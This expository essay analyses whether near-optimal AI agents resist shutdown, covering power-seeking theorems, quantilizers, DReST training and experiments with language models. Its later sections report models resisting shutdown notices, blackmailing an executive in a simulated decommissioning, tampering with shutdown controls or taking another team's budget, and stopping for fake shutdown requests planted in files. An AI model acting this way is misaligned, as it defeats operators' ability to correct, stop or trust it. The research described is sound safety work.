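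If shutting down is optimal for some goal, the shutdown state has a higher reward than any state the agent could revisit often enough for its discounted visits to exceed 1. Swapping the two rewards makes shutdown suboptimal, because the agent could collect the higher one repeatedly by staying on. With n states that can be revisited this often, at least n of every n + 1 possible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. With ten, the share is at least 10/11, or about 91%.

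The agent in this theorem still exactly maximizes whatever goal it has learned, but an example shows how far the result can extend to agents that fall slightly short of that. Suppose γ is 0.99, the agent's only alternative to shutdown is a state where it can stay forever, and rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The theorem guarantees only that at least half of the goals favor staying on. In fact 99.5% do, since shutdown is best only if its reward is at least 100 times the other state's. Shutdown comes within 1 of the best value, or 1% of the most the agent could earn, for only 1.5% of goals. For almost-maximizers, this example gives a much stronger result than the theorem does.

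The tendency to avoid shutdown is strong because the off state gives reward only once. If it gave reward at every step, as in the earlier theorems on average reward, shutdown would be best for half of the goals and within 1% of the best for 51%. The assumption that rewards are never negative matters just as much. If rewards were uniform between −1 and 1, staying on would bring negative reward half the time, and shutdown would be best for exactly half of the goals.

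Krakovna and Kramar list their simplifying assumptions, which include a high discount factor and a completely unfamiliar situation. The most doubtful assumption is probably that training selects a goal at random from all those compatible with the data. This makes the rewards of unfamiliar states unrelated to those of familiar ones, so an agent that learned to value sensible things in training would value new things arbitrarily.

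### Satisficers and quantilizers by design

Agents that do not maximize may still avoid shutdown. Some researchers have hoped to escape the dangers of maximization by building such agents, and a satisficer is the obvious candidate because it does not need to gain the last 0.1% of value. But if any option is good enough for a satisficer, the best option is too. A satisficer that accepts any plan worth at least 99 may comply with a shutdown request in the warehouse, or it may equally well block the signal.

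Setting an upper limit on expected utility as well does not solve the problem. Suppose an agent with utilities from 0 to 1 must keep its expected utility between 0.8 and 0.95. If the most extreme maximizing plan is worth 1 and doing nothing is worth 0, the agent can follow the extreme plan 90% of the time and do nothing the other 10%, for an expected utility of 0.9.

An agent can have a modest goal and still maximize its chance of achieving it. The warehouse robot wants only one finished stock count and gains nothing from a second, but it resists shutdown to raise the probability of finishing that one from 99.9% to 100%.

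Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a more careful design, the quantilizer, in a 2016 workshop paper. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the post that announced it, gives the example of an agent that is meant to make money on the stock market and whose utility function ignores whether it causes a crash. The operators do care about a crash, and a maximizer may find a plan that exploits the omission.

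A quantilizer starts with a distribution over actions that its designers trust, such as the actions a competent person would take. It ranks these actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q by probability, and picks one at random in proportion to its original probability. This divides the original probabilities by q, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was. For any nonnegative measure of harm, the quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. This bound holds even if the designers don't know which actions are harmful.

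Suppose people given a task would be equally likely to choose any of 1,000 plans, which a utility function values at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 100. The highest-valued plan disables the off switch, which does 500 units of harm that the utility function leaves out.

| Agent | Probability of disabling the switch | Expected harm | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted distribution | 0.1% | 0.5 | 50.05 |
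| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 1% | 5 | 95.05 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 10% | 50 | 99.55 |
| Exact maximizer | 100% | 500 | 100 |

In this example the bound is exact, because the harmful plan is the highest-ranked one. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 is within 1% of the best value and still leaves the switch alone 90% of the time. An almost-maximizer that knew about the harm could avoid it by taking the second-best plan, losing only 0.1. But near-optimality doesn't guarantee that an agent will do this, whereas the bound holds for every quantilizer with a trustworthy starting distribution.

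Turner and Tadepalli prove that quantilizers also tend toward the larger set of options, but only when the starting distribution is uniform. In the Pac-Man example, survival already has a probability of 2/3 under that distribution. If the starting distribution instead comes from people who comply with 99.9% of shutdown requests, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 resists at most 1% of the time, whatever its goal.

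The protection is weaker in several cases. A task that people almost never accomplish requires a tiny q, and then the bound allows almost anything. If the trusted distribution contains a small chance of an enormous harm, multiplying that chance by 1/q may be unacceptable. An agent that quantilizes each of ten successive decisions with q = 0.1 can make a particular sequence of actions up to 10 billion times as likely as people would. Quantilizing over whole plans avoids this compounding, but it requires a trusted distribution over whole plans.

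### The dispute about optimal policies

Turner and Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, argued online about whether theorems on optimal policies are worth having. Ngo first questioned the claim that most utility functions lead to instrumental behavior. He argued that an agent that takes some of its actions at random is simple to build, but describing it as a perfect maximizer requires an enormously complicated utility function. If we count such functions, it is unclear why most utility functions should lead to instrumental behavior. Turner conceded that sampling uniformly over utility functions on entire histories of the universe might not produce it. He defended the claim for reward functions, where rewards add up over time and an agent therefore usually has some repeatable way of earning more.

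Ngo's deeper objection was that optimal policies are the wrong thing to study, because in anything like the real world they would be impossibly complex and require infinite computation. He compared an optimal policy to a cheat sheet, which can produce the same answers as skill in simple cases but isn't the same thing. He thought studying ε-optimal behavior would be only slightly more useful.

Turner replied that optimal behavior is easier to analyze and is a sensible first step. He also argued that we can often rule out some of a capable agent's actions without being able to predict which one it will take. For example, he could not predict Garry Kasparov's opening move, but he was confident that Kasparov would not let him checkmate in two moves. Similarly, he argued, if people can see that staying on serves most goals better than shutting down, a superintelligent agent can see it too.

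The chess analogy works because checkmate loses the whole game. But Kasparov might well choose an opening slightly worse than the best one, so an expert who knew the best opening couldn't conclude that he would play it. Turner's argument shows that a capable agent would notice the advantage of staying on. Whether the agent acts on it depends on how large the advantage is and how the agent treats small differences.

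The set of ε-optimal policies can include both policies that always resist shutdown and policies that accept it, so ε-optimality alone does not predict whether an agent will avoid shutdown. Predicting this requires either a large loss from shutdown or a more specific account of how the agent chooses, such as Turner and Tadepalli's requirement that its choices depend only on expected utilities.

Ngo also pointed out that trained agents may not have goals resembling reward functions. Neural networks might be good at learning rules of conduct but bad at learning to plan for outcomes. In that case, agents could do well on almost any reward function without developing instrumental goals.

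Turner later added a note to the exchange saying that Ngo had been right about optimal policies and that not listening to him had made Turner's own work much less impactful. He still thinks the theorems are informative when read as statements about the goals inside an agent that plans, rather than about optimal policies for the reward function used in training.

Others think an agent needs only to care about the future to have a reason to resist change, whether or not it maximizes anything. An agent that wants to be honest and helpful next year as well as today has a reason to prevent changes that would make it otherwise, though something else it cares about may outweigh that reason. This seems right, and it explains why instrumental behavior doesn't require perfect coherence. But the reason can be as weak as the warehouse robot's, which a small concern for obedience outweighs.

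An agent that now values obedience has the usual reason to keep its present goals. There is therefore little reason to expect, as some people do, that concern for the future will overwhelm its other concerns as it becomes more intelligent and reflects on its values. If that did happen, even weak reasons to resist shutdown would decide what the agent does.

### Thorstad's objections to the counts

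Thorstad separates the usefulness of power from its pursuit. He also points out that the most alarming conclusions need a stronger claim, that a wide range of agents will pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. He argues that a theorem about shutdown adds little support for this claim. Agents trying to take over would resist being switched off, but this does not show that agents will try to take over. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would also accumulate resources at others' expense, but Thorstad notes that they give no extended argument for this.

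He also challenges the counting with an example he calls Dreamland, which replaces the single off state with a large network of states. The agent can move from any of these states to any other in one step, but it can never leave the network once it has entered. In each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of every future available elsewhere, and the theorem implies that most reward functions favor entering it.

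Suppose an agent that maximizes average reward can settle in three ordinary states or be switched off, and all the rewards differ. Shutdown is best for a quarter of the ways to reassign the rewards among these states. If we replace the off state with 97 dream states, the best state is in Dreamland for 97% of the reassignments.

Thorstad argues that if agents would enter Dreamland, developers have an easy way to make them harmless. If a sophisticated agent would instead recognize that the dream states are all alike and value them about equally, as Thorstad finds plausible, then we can infer little about its preferences from the number of states, whether the choice involves Dreamland or an ordinary off switch.

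One reply is to count only distinctions that could plausibly matter to a goal. Dreamland would then count as one or two options, while the world outside would still contain many. This seems a reasonable repair, but it requires knowing which distinctions matter to trained agents, a question the original count avoided by treating all states alike. Krakovna and Kramar's theorem has the same difficulty. The agent can revisit dream states indefinitely, so adding them increases n and raises the share of goals that count as avoiding shutdown, even though the operators would probably be content with an agent that stayed in Dreamland.

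Thorstad's last objection is that we can learn little about any actual agent from facts about permuted goals, because an agent maximizes its own values, not rearrangements of them. Counting permutations is presumably meant to show that an agent that accepts shutdown is lucky to have such values, since it could easily have had others. Thorstad compares this with his own choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a value function that favors robbery, but he could not easily have ended up with it. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of permutations that favor crime but does not make him any more likely to commit one.

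*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* anticipated part of this. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some rearrangements are more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify good reward functions, but add that it may be hard to find one without bad incentives. Krakovna and Kramar's model offers a partial answer, since it permutes only the rewards that training leaves undetermined. Thorstad presumably learned a good deal about robbery while growing up, whereas an agent that had never encountered anything like a shutdown request in training would have less to guide it.

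The reply therefore holds only to the extent that deployment differs from training. If developers include realistic shutdown requests in training, those states are no longer new, and the theorem doesn't apply to them. It would still apply to situations the developers failed to foresee, if the agent's values there were arbitrary. Thorstad expects an intelligent agent to extend what it has learned to new cases, as people do. Whether it would depends on how training works, and counting permutations can't settle that.

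## Experiments with trained agents that score about the same

Researchers can train agents and watch how they treat options of nearly equal value, which counting possible goals cannot show. The evidence is clearest in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. The designers write the reward, so they can measure how much of it a policy gives up compared with the best policy they know of. Nobody can write down a language model's goal, if it has one, so similar observations of language models support much weaker conclusions.

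### Preferred actions that keep changing

Agents of the DQN family use a neural network to estimate the value of every action, then take the action with the highest estimate. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured how often that top-ranked action changes during training on 15 Atari games. Their two agents, a version of DQN and the later R2D2, had 1.7 and 5.5 million parameters, which is very small by present standards. Such agents keep an older copy of their network to stabilize learning, and the researchers compared this copy with the current network when it was exactly one update behind.

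A single update changed the top-ranked action in about 9% of states for the DQN agent and 6% for R2D2. The top-ranked action in an average state changes about a million times over the ten million updates of a typical DQN run. People who build such agents had expected much slower change. The researchers had asked more than 50 of them, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates it would take to change the top-ranked action in 10% of states, and the median answer was 1,000.

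An agent's policy keeps changing after its score has stopped improving. Late in training, about 5% of top-ranked actions still changed with each update. This happened even in Pong, where the agent's play was arguably already optimal. Schaul and colleagues attribute it to what they call the null space, the set of policies that have the same value as a given policy in every state. For example, if a character can't steer while falling, it doesn't matter which direction the agent presses. Similarly, going up and then left may lead to the same place as going left and then up. If the null space around the optimal policy is large, an agent can keep changing its policy without losing points.

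Exact ties between actions explain some of the changes, but not most of them. Small gaps between action estimates also matter, because a slight shift in two nearly equal estimates can reverse their order. A learning rule that artificially lowers the estimates of inferior actions widened the gaps and substantially reduced churn. Replacing the deep network with a linear one reduced churn dramatically. The researchers conclude that churn comes from noisy updates to a network in which every update affects every state.

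The per-update rates don't show how far the policy moves over time, because an action can flip back and forth between the same two alternatives. The researchers also didn't report the true loss from each flip. The evidence that these losses are small overall is that the score stayed flat.

The flips affect what the agent does and provide much of its exploration. DQN agents normally explore by taking occasional random actions. Agents trained without those actions still did well in many games, but performance collapsed in most games when the agents also acted on the older copy of the network, which changes only once every 120,000 frames.

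Schaul and colleagues did not study shutdown, but if an agent of this kind valued accepting and refusing a shutdown request almost equally, its preferred action could change from one update to the next. Testing one version would then reveal little about the version produced a few minutes later in training.

### Diverse policies under a near-optimality constraint

In *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*, Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022) trained a set of policies to behave as differently from one another as possible while each obtained at least a fraction α of the best value. They trained one policy on the task reward alone and used its score as an estimate of the best value. The other policies received a weighted mix of the task reward and a bonus for differing from the most similar policy in the set. The weight on the task reward rises when a policy's score is below the threshold and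 falls when it is above.

The main experiment used a simulated two-legged body that earns reward for standing. The researchers compared policies by their average joint positions and velocities. With α = 0.9, a set of ten policies included standing on both legs, standing on either leg, lifting the free leg forward or backward, spreading the legs and stamping. Lowering α produced more variety because more policies qualified. Policies in larger sets were harder to keep distinct.

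Zahavy and colleagues also tried a simpler approach, adding the task reward and the diversity bonus with fixed weights. As they varied the weights, the results jumped from diverse policies that did the task badly to good policies with no diversity, with little in between. With the constrained version, the results changed smoothly with α. This difference resembles the one between the best choice and the near-optimal set in the θx example, although these agents were neural networks with no guarantee of finding an optimum.

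A threshold set as a fraction of the best value depends on where the reward scale has its zero, as the warehouse robot's percentage loss did. *Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic* (2024), which describes a later method of the same kind, states that the definition assumes a positive best value. Even when the best value is positive, adding a constant to every reward can change which agents pass. If standing earns 1 per step and lying on the floor earns 0, adding 9 to each gives 10 and 9, so an agent could pass at α = 0.9 by lying on the floor.

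The constraint also applies to the average over time, not to the value from every state, so a policy that stood perfectly 90% of the time and lay down for the rest would pass at α = 0.9.

The researchers tested whether this variety was useful by changing the simulated body or its surroundings, for example by repeatedly disabling two joints. They ran each of the ten policies for ten episodes in the changed environment, picked the best, and measured it over 40 more. The diverse set did as well as a single policy trained only on the task reward after small changes, and 1.5 to 2 times as well after large ones. Policies that perform almost equally well in one environment can therefore perform very differently in another, so developers can't assume that agents with the same test score will behave alike after deployment.

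DOMiNO shows that very different near-optimal policies exist in these tasks and that training can find them when it rewards policies for differing from each other. It doesn't show how often ordinary training produces them. The churn results come from ordinary training, but they concern changes in individual actions, many of which may not matter.

### Training away the preference about length

An agent that falls slightly short of maximizing may accept shutdown because it loses little by doing so. The philosopher Elliott Thornley and his co-authors try to get agents to accept shutdown in another way, by training them to have no preference about how long they run. They count an agent as preferring one option to another if it reliably chooses that option, and as lacking a preference if it sometimes chooses each. They aim for a condition they call Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories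 (POST), where a trajectory is a complete run from start to shutdown. A POST agent has preferences between many pairs of runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths.

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tested the idea in gridworlds, small boards of square cells. In their main example, the agent moves one cell at a time and the run ends after four steps, unless the agent enters a cell with a button that delays the end by four steps. The board has three coins, worth 1, 2 and 3. The best an agent can do is collect the coin worth 2 in a short run and the coin worth 3 in a long run.

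A conventional reward function gives the agent a reward equal to the value of each coin it collects. Agents trained with it learned to press the button almost every time and then collect the coin worth 3.

The alternative is called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent plays a series of 64 runs and earns less for run lengths it has already chosen often. In the i-th run of the series, a coin of value c pays

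λ^(N − (i−1)/k) · (c/m).

N is the number of times the agent has already chosen this run length, k is the number of possible lengths (two here), m is the most reward the agent could collect in a run of this length, and λ is a constant below 1, set to 0.9. Dividing by m gives the best short run and the best long run the same reward before the discount.

In a series of two runs where the agent always takes the best coin, the first run gives a reward of 1. The second gives 0.9^0.5, or about 0.95, if it has the same length as the first, and 0.9^−0.5, or about 1.05, if it has the other length. Alternating would earn 2.05 in total, but the agent can't tell which run of the series it is in, so it can't plan to alternate. Its best option is to choose a length at random, which earns 2.00 on average, while always choosing the same length earns 1.95.

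Thornley and colleagues prove a theorem extending this to a series of any length, under which any policy that maximizes the DReST reward chooses every run length equally often and collects as much as possible in each. The theorem seems to need a correction for long series. With λ = 0.9 and 64 runs, an agent that chooses each length with probability 0.5 earns about 66.9 over the series, but one that chooses one length with probability 0.7 earns about 67.6. Late in a long series, choosing the less common length earns a large bonus, so the agent gains a little by keeping one length uncommon. Any probability from 0.2 to 0.8 earns within 4% of the maximum, while always choosing the same length earns only about 19. So the reward strongly discourages always choosing the same length, but an agent that nearly maximizes it may still favor one length most of the time.

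The researchers trained ten agents with each reward function and scored them on two measures. Usefulness is the share of coin value the agent collects, out of the total available in a run of the length it chose. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which is 1 if it picks the two lengths equally often and 0 if it always picks the same one.

| Reward function | Usefulness | Neutrality |
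|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 0.936 | 0.199 |
| DReST | 0.900 | 0.995 |

A neutrality of 0.199 corresponds to choosing the same length about 97% of the time. The DReST agents pressed the button about half the time, collecting the coin worth 3 when they did and the coin worth 2 when they didn't. They learned to collect coins about as quickly as the other agents did, although they were being trained to do two things at once.

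Designers of more capable agents may not know m, the most an agent could earn in a run of each length. In a second experiment, the researchers left out the division by m and varied how much more reward one length gave than the other. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 even when one coin was worth ten times the other. But 0.5 is a loose standard, since an agent that chooses the same length 89% of the time reaches it.

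### Why this is different from slack

The DReST agents are not almost-maximizers of coins. Ignoring the discount for delay, an agent that presses the button half the time collects 2.5 coins on average, 17% fewer than the 3 collected by an agent that always presses it. Usefulness does not reflect this loss because it is measured only against agents that run equally long.

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) illustrates the structure of such preferences with ice cream. Someone might sometimes choose pistachio over mint and sometimes the reverse, do the same with pistachio and mint choc chip, yet always choose mint choc chip over mint. No utility function can represent this exactly, because pistachio would need the same utility as both mint and mint choc chip, which would then have the same utility as each other.

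An agent with slack can produce the same pattern. Suppose it treats any two options within 0.1 of each other as interchangeable. If pistachio is worth 0, mint −0.08 and mint choc chip 0.08, it has no settled choice between pistachio and either of the others but always picks mint choc chip over mint. But if the mint choc chip gets much better, this agent always chooses it over pistachio. Similarly, a warehouse robot that accepts shutdown only because it loses little will stop accepting it when it has more to lose. By contrast, Thornley emphasizes that a POST agent won't come to prefer the longer run, however much that run improves.

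Real agents usually choose between actions that make shutdown more or less likely at various times, and rarely between runs of known length. Thornley argues that POST, with some other conditions, leads an agent to maximize expected utility while ignoring how its actions change the probability of each run length. Suppose a robot counts 10 shelves an hour and may run for one hour or two. If it leaves its off switch alone, there is an 80% chance that the operators switch it off after the first hour. Blocking the switch reduces that chance to 10% but takes the time the robot needs to count one shelf.

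An ordinary maximizer blocks the switch, because blocking gives an expected 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 19 = 18 shelves, while leaving the switch alone gives 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 12. An agent of the kind Thornley describes compares the two actions separately for each run length. Blocking gives 9 shelves instead of 10 if the run lasts one hour, and 19 instead of 20 if it lasts two, so this agent leaves the switch alone.

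This argument rests on two assumptions that Thornley and colleagues list: an agent must give something up to resist shutdown, and an agent without a preference between two outcomes won't give anything up to make one of them more likely. They think capable agents would probably satisfy these conditions, but call the argument "somewhat speculative". The gridworld experiments don't test the argument, because the result of every action is certain. They show that DReST can train simple agents to choose run lengths at random, which is far from showing that a capable agent would leave its off switch alone.

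In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Thorstad reports that Carissa Cullen and colleagues obtained similar results in 2026 with deep reinforcement learning agents. He objects to how much value neutral agents can give up. If pressing the button made many more coins available, a conventional agent would press it and collect them, while a neutral agent would still press it only half the time. The loss grows without limit as the extra coins become more valuable. He adds that people often want an agent to keep working because it can do more good that way.

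The objection is correct for expected coins. Cullen and colleagues accept that their sense of usefulness differs from the ordinary one, and Thornley and colleagues chose their measure deliberately, because they regard agents that prefer longer runs as dangerous. How serious the loss is in practice depends on how often an agent's work benefits from running longer, whether people can decide for it when to do so, and what counts as shutdown. If an empty battery counts, the robot has no reason to give up anything to recharge.

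### Language models and a notice of shutdown

Researchers study shutdown in language models by giving a model a task that conflicts with being shut down and counting how often it prevents the shutdown.

In the best-known experiment of this kind, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, thirteen models had to solve a list of math problems, requesting one at a time. Partway through, a notice told the model that its next request would trigger a shutdown. The researchers counted the model as resisting if it still managed to reach later problems. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. *The Law of Stop* (2026) adds that the study involved over 100,000 trials and that some models resisted up to 97% of the time, even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown.

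In this setting, a model that is shut down loses the chance to solve its remaining problems, and the original instructions offer no benefit to offset that loss. Thorstad therefore finds the initial result unsurprising. The researchers asked the models to finish a task, and nothing suggested that the shutdown had any purpose beyond interrupting it.

The wording had a much larger effect. When the prompt also asked the models to comply with a shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance was still 67% when it was told to comply even if this interfered with its task, but fell to 2% when it was told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

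The rival explanation is that the models were trying to work out what people wanted from conflicting instructions. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind tested this in 2025. According to Thorstad, they began with a version of the prompt that already asked for compliance, then told three leading models that complying meant continuing to request problems. Resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they told the models that the shutdown would wipe them out and make way for a more capable system. If the models had been protecting themselves, learning this should have made them resist more.

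This is good evidence that ambiguity accounts for much of the resistance. It leaves some unexplained, since "allow yourself to be shut down" is not especially ambiguous and Grok 4 still resisted about 70% of the time. Thorstad replies that the problem lies largely with one model out of thirteen, which was already known for safety problems. That is true of the trials that explicitly asked models to comply, but three models resisted in the original condition, and a user who forgets to mention shutdown would be closer to that condition. His stronger point is that one study of one harmless task is weak evidence of what models would do when shutting them down could prevent a catastrophe.

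*The Law of Stop* describes a more extreme test by the AI company Anthropic, in which leading models in a simulated company faced decommissioning and blackmailed the executive responsible in 79% to 96% of runs. Scenarios of this kind have a different weakness, because a model may be playing the part a dramatic story seems to call for.

### The tests of 2026

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, used ordinary office tasks to try to avoid both problems. In each of the seven tasks, a model works in a computer terminal and can either follow an official procedure or take a shortcut. The shortcuts include taking another team's computing budget without approval and tampering with the controls that are about to end a training run or shut down a machine. They ran ten models through eight versions of each task, three times per version, for a total of 1,680 runs.

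Models took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of these. Telling the models that success was critical made little difference. Blocking the official route, so that only the shortcut could complete the task, raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points. We would expect this increase if models give more weight to rules when following them requires little sacrifice, but also if they try the official route first and look for alternatives when it fails.

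Even with the official route blocked, agents followed the rule in most runs. Each version had 210 runs, so even if all 86 shortcuts had occurred in this one, the rate would have been 41%. An agent that cared only about finishing the task and could use the shortcut would have taken it nearly every time.

The newest test addresses another source of ambiguity, whether a request to stop is genuine. Language models routinely read text written by strangers, and a command hidden in a file may be an attack. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Thornley, insert a shutdown request into a recorded work session and observe how the model responds. The model can stop, ask for a delay, refuse, or first check a digital signature to confirm that the request comes from its operator. They ran 63,000 trials on seven models, using sessions of coding and other computer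 work and inserting six kinds of request at ten points in each session.

The models failed to comply in 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of trials in the three collections of sessions. In a separate round, Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check and the accompanying instructions. In a third round, they planted fake shutdown requests in files and data that the models read; the right response to these requests is to carry on. The following results come from Terminal-Bench 2, a set of tasks for models to do in a computer terminal.

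| Model | Failed to comply, signature check available | Failed to comply, no check | Stopped for a fake request, no check (out of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, ignored 23% of unverified requests but complied with every request in the version with the signature check. A signature helps the model verify a request without changing what it gains by finishing the task, so most of that 23% presumably came from doubt about who was asking. However, the version with the check also said explicitly that the model could stop, and clearer instructions alone reduced resistance in the earlier experiments, so the check may not explain the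 whole difference. Without the check, the models that stopped most readily for genuine requests also tended to stop for fake ones, so a model can have a low rate of resistance because it obeys anyone.

Doubt about authority doesn't explain every failure to comply. In sessions recorded from real software developers, 61% of the failures came after the model had checked the signature and found it valid. Some models gave the unfinished task as their reason. In one case, Kimi K3 confirmed a request and then asked for a delay because it had fixed the problem but not yet submitted the fix.

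Some patterns fit the idea that models weigh what they would lose. In all three collections, the models complied most often when the request explained that the team had cancelled the task, so further work had no value. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, failures rose from 0.3% early in a session to 1.2% late, and more models claimed to be nearly done. On Terminal-Bench 2, however, failures peaked near the middle and fell towards the end. Biyani and colleagues also acknowledge that stated reasons are weak evidence of what caused a response, and the model gave no reason in about half of the failures on SWE-bench Verified.

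### Why a resistance rate does not measure a value gap

Whether a model is near-optimal depends on how we score it. Suppose that in the math test shutdown would cost a model half of the problems, and that we score it by the share it solves. A model that resists 95% of the time averages 0.975, within 2.5% of the best. When the prompt asks it to comply and it resists only 2% of the time, it averages 0.51, far from the best. If we instead give a score of 1 for following the operators' latest request and 0 for ignoring it, resisting 2% of the time scores 0.98. The same behavior is near-optimal under one score and far from optimal under the other, and we can't tell from the test which score, if either, corresponds to anything inside the model.

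Finding a utility function that fits a model's behavior doesn't show that the model is pursuing that goal, since even Grace's twitching creature maximizes some utility function. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues state that their benchmark does not identify whether a model represents or exploits a learned reward function. Even if we knew the goal, a model might resist 5% of requests because it is indifferent between resisting and complying and occasionally resists, because it considers 5% of the requests fake, or because it misreads them. Judged by that goal, the model might lose almost no value if it is indifferent, but a great deal if it misreads the requests.

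The difficulty remains when we fit a model of choice to the data. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the Boltzmann rule to estimate how closely a language model's choices follow the values assigned to the options. The fitted precision does not show why the choices depart from those values. A low precision may mean that the language model chooses somewhat randomly, that it reasons badly about the consequences, or that the assumed values are wrong. The rule may even fit well when the language model computes no values at all.

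Researchers could learn more by directly varying how much work would be lost in a shutdown. They could shut a model down with 1%, 10% or 50% of its work remaining, offer a replacement that finishes the work with a stated probability, and keep the wording and authority of the shutdown request fixed. If resistance rose steadily with the loss, that would be evidence that the model responds to the stakes as an almost-maximizer of finished work might. *Instrumental Choices* comes closest by comparing an open official route with a blocked one, but two levels of loss are too few to show the shape of the relationship, and a model whose choices depend on rules as well as results could show the same trend.

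## Evidence from economics and human experiments

In an experiment with people, researchers can set the loss from a poor choice in dollars, which they can't do for a language model whose goal nobody knows. Economists have run such experiments since at least 1960. They have also studied markets in which everyone's choices are only nearly optimal, because one person's small departure from the best choice can change what is best for everyone else.

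### Cooperation among near-maximizers

In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies, so nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. In an ε-equilibrium, nobody can gain more than ε by doing so. *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives* (Radner, 1980) applies this weaker condition to firms that choose how much to produce over a limited number of periods. If the firms are satisfied with profits close to those from their best replies, and the industry lasts long enough compared with the number of firms, they can behave like a cartel.

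The prisoner's dilemma is an example. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Both players know they will play 100 rounds.

In round 100, defecting earns 5 points instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Both players therefore defect, and nothing they do in round 99 can change that. So defecting is also better in round 99, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In the exact equilibrium, the players defect in every round and finish with 100 points each.

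Now suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, and defects from then on. Both finish with 300 points. A player who first defects in round 100 gains 2 points. One who first defects in round 99 gains 2 points but loses 2 in the last round, and any earlier defection loses points overall. The best deviation therefore gains 2 points, or 0.02 per round. If both players accept a value gap of that size, they can cooperate throughout and earn three times as much as exact maximizers. In a game of 1,000 rounds the gap is 0.002 per round, so for any fixed ε > 0 per round, a long enough game allows full cooperation.

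The result depends on how we measure ε. If players choose without randomizing and will not give up even 1 point in total, they must defect in every round, however long the game is. If anybody cooperated, whoever did so last would gain at least 1 point by defecting in that round and every later one.

Players might also measure the gap from the current round onward, averaged over the rounds that remain. Cooperating in the last round then has a gap of 2, because only one round remains. Players who accept an average gap of at most 0.1 can pass up a gain of 2 only while at least 20 rounds remain. They can cooperate through round 81 and then defect, but they can't cooperate to the end.

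Constant defection is still an ε-equilibrium in all these cases, so both players can be near-optimal whether they finish with 100 points or 300.

### Small private losses and large market effects

In 1985 Akerlof and Yellen used near-optimal behavior to explain business cycles. In their model, some firms leave their prices and wages unchanged when the money supply changes. Each of these firms is near a smooth optimum, so its loss is only second order, but the effect on output and employment is first order. Even a change in the money supply that everyone expected can therefore affect business activity.

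Suppose a firm can make each unit for $1 and its sales are proportional to 1/p³, where p is its price. Its best price is $1.50. If the money supply and wages both rise by 5%, the best price rises to about $1.58, and a firm that stays at $1.50 earns 0.8% less profit than it could. If every firm raises its price by 5%, customers can buy only what they bought before, but if no firm does, they can buy 5% more. If money and wages rise by 1%, a firm loses only 0.03% of its profit by keeping its old price, but output can still rise by 1%.

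The effect on the market requires firms to err in the same direction. If half set their prices 5% too high and the other half 5% too low, each would lose about as much as before, but the average price would hardly change. In Akerlof and Yellen's model, the near-optimal firms all keep their old prices. *Demand Disturbances and Aggregate Fluctuations* describes a similar effect in a competitive economy where some firms hire more workers and produce more whenever demand rises. This costs each of those firms very little, but it makes output rise and fall with demand.

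The size of the effect also depends heavily on how the other firms respond. If they want to keep their prices close to their competitors' prices, they will raise them less, and a few inert firms can limit price increases across the whole market. If they gain by moving their prices in the opposite direction from their competitors, a few fully rational firms may cancel most of the effect.

These models show that small losses can have large consequences, but not how often people accept such losses. Laboratory experiments provide better evidence on that question.

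### The dispute over first-price auctions

In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. Experimenters usually assign each participant a random private value for the object and pay the winner the difference between that value and the winning bid. Suppose there are four bidders, whose values are independent and uniform between $0 and $10. If they are all "risk-neutral", meaning they care only about expected money, each bids three-quarters of their value in equilibrium. In experiments, people consistently bid more.

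The loss from overbidding is often tiny. Consider a bidder with a value of $8 whose three rivals all bid three-quarters of their values:

| Bid | Chance of winning | Expected profit | Loss compared with the best bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5.20 | 33% | $0.93 | $0.09 |
| $6.00 | 51% | $1.02 | $0 |
| $6.40 | 62% | $0.99 | $0.03 |
| $6.80 | 75% | $0.89 | $0.13 |

With a value of $4, every loss is 16 times smaller, so bidding 85% of the value costs less than a cent.

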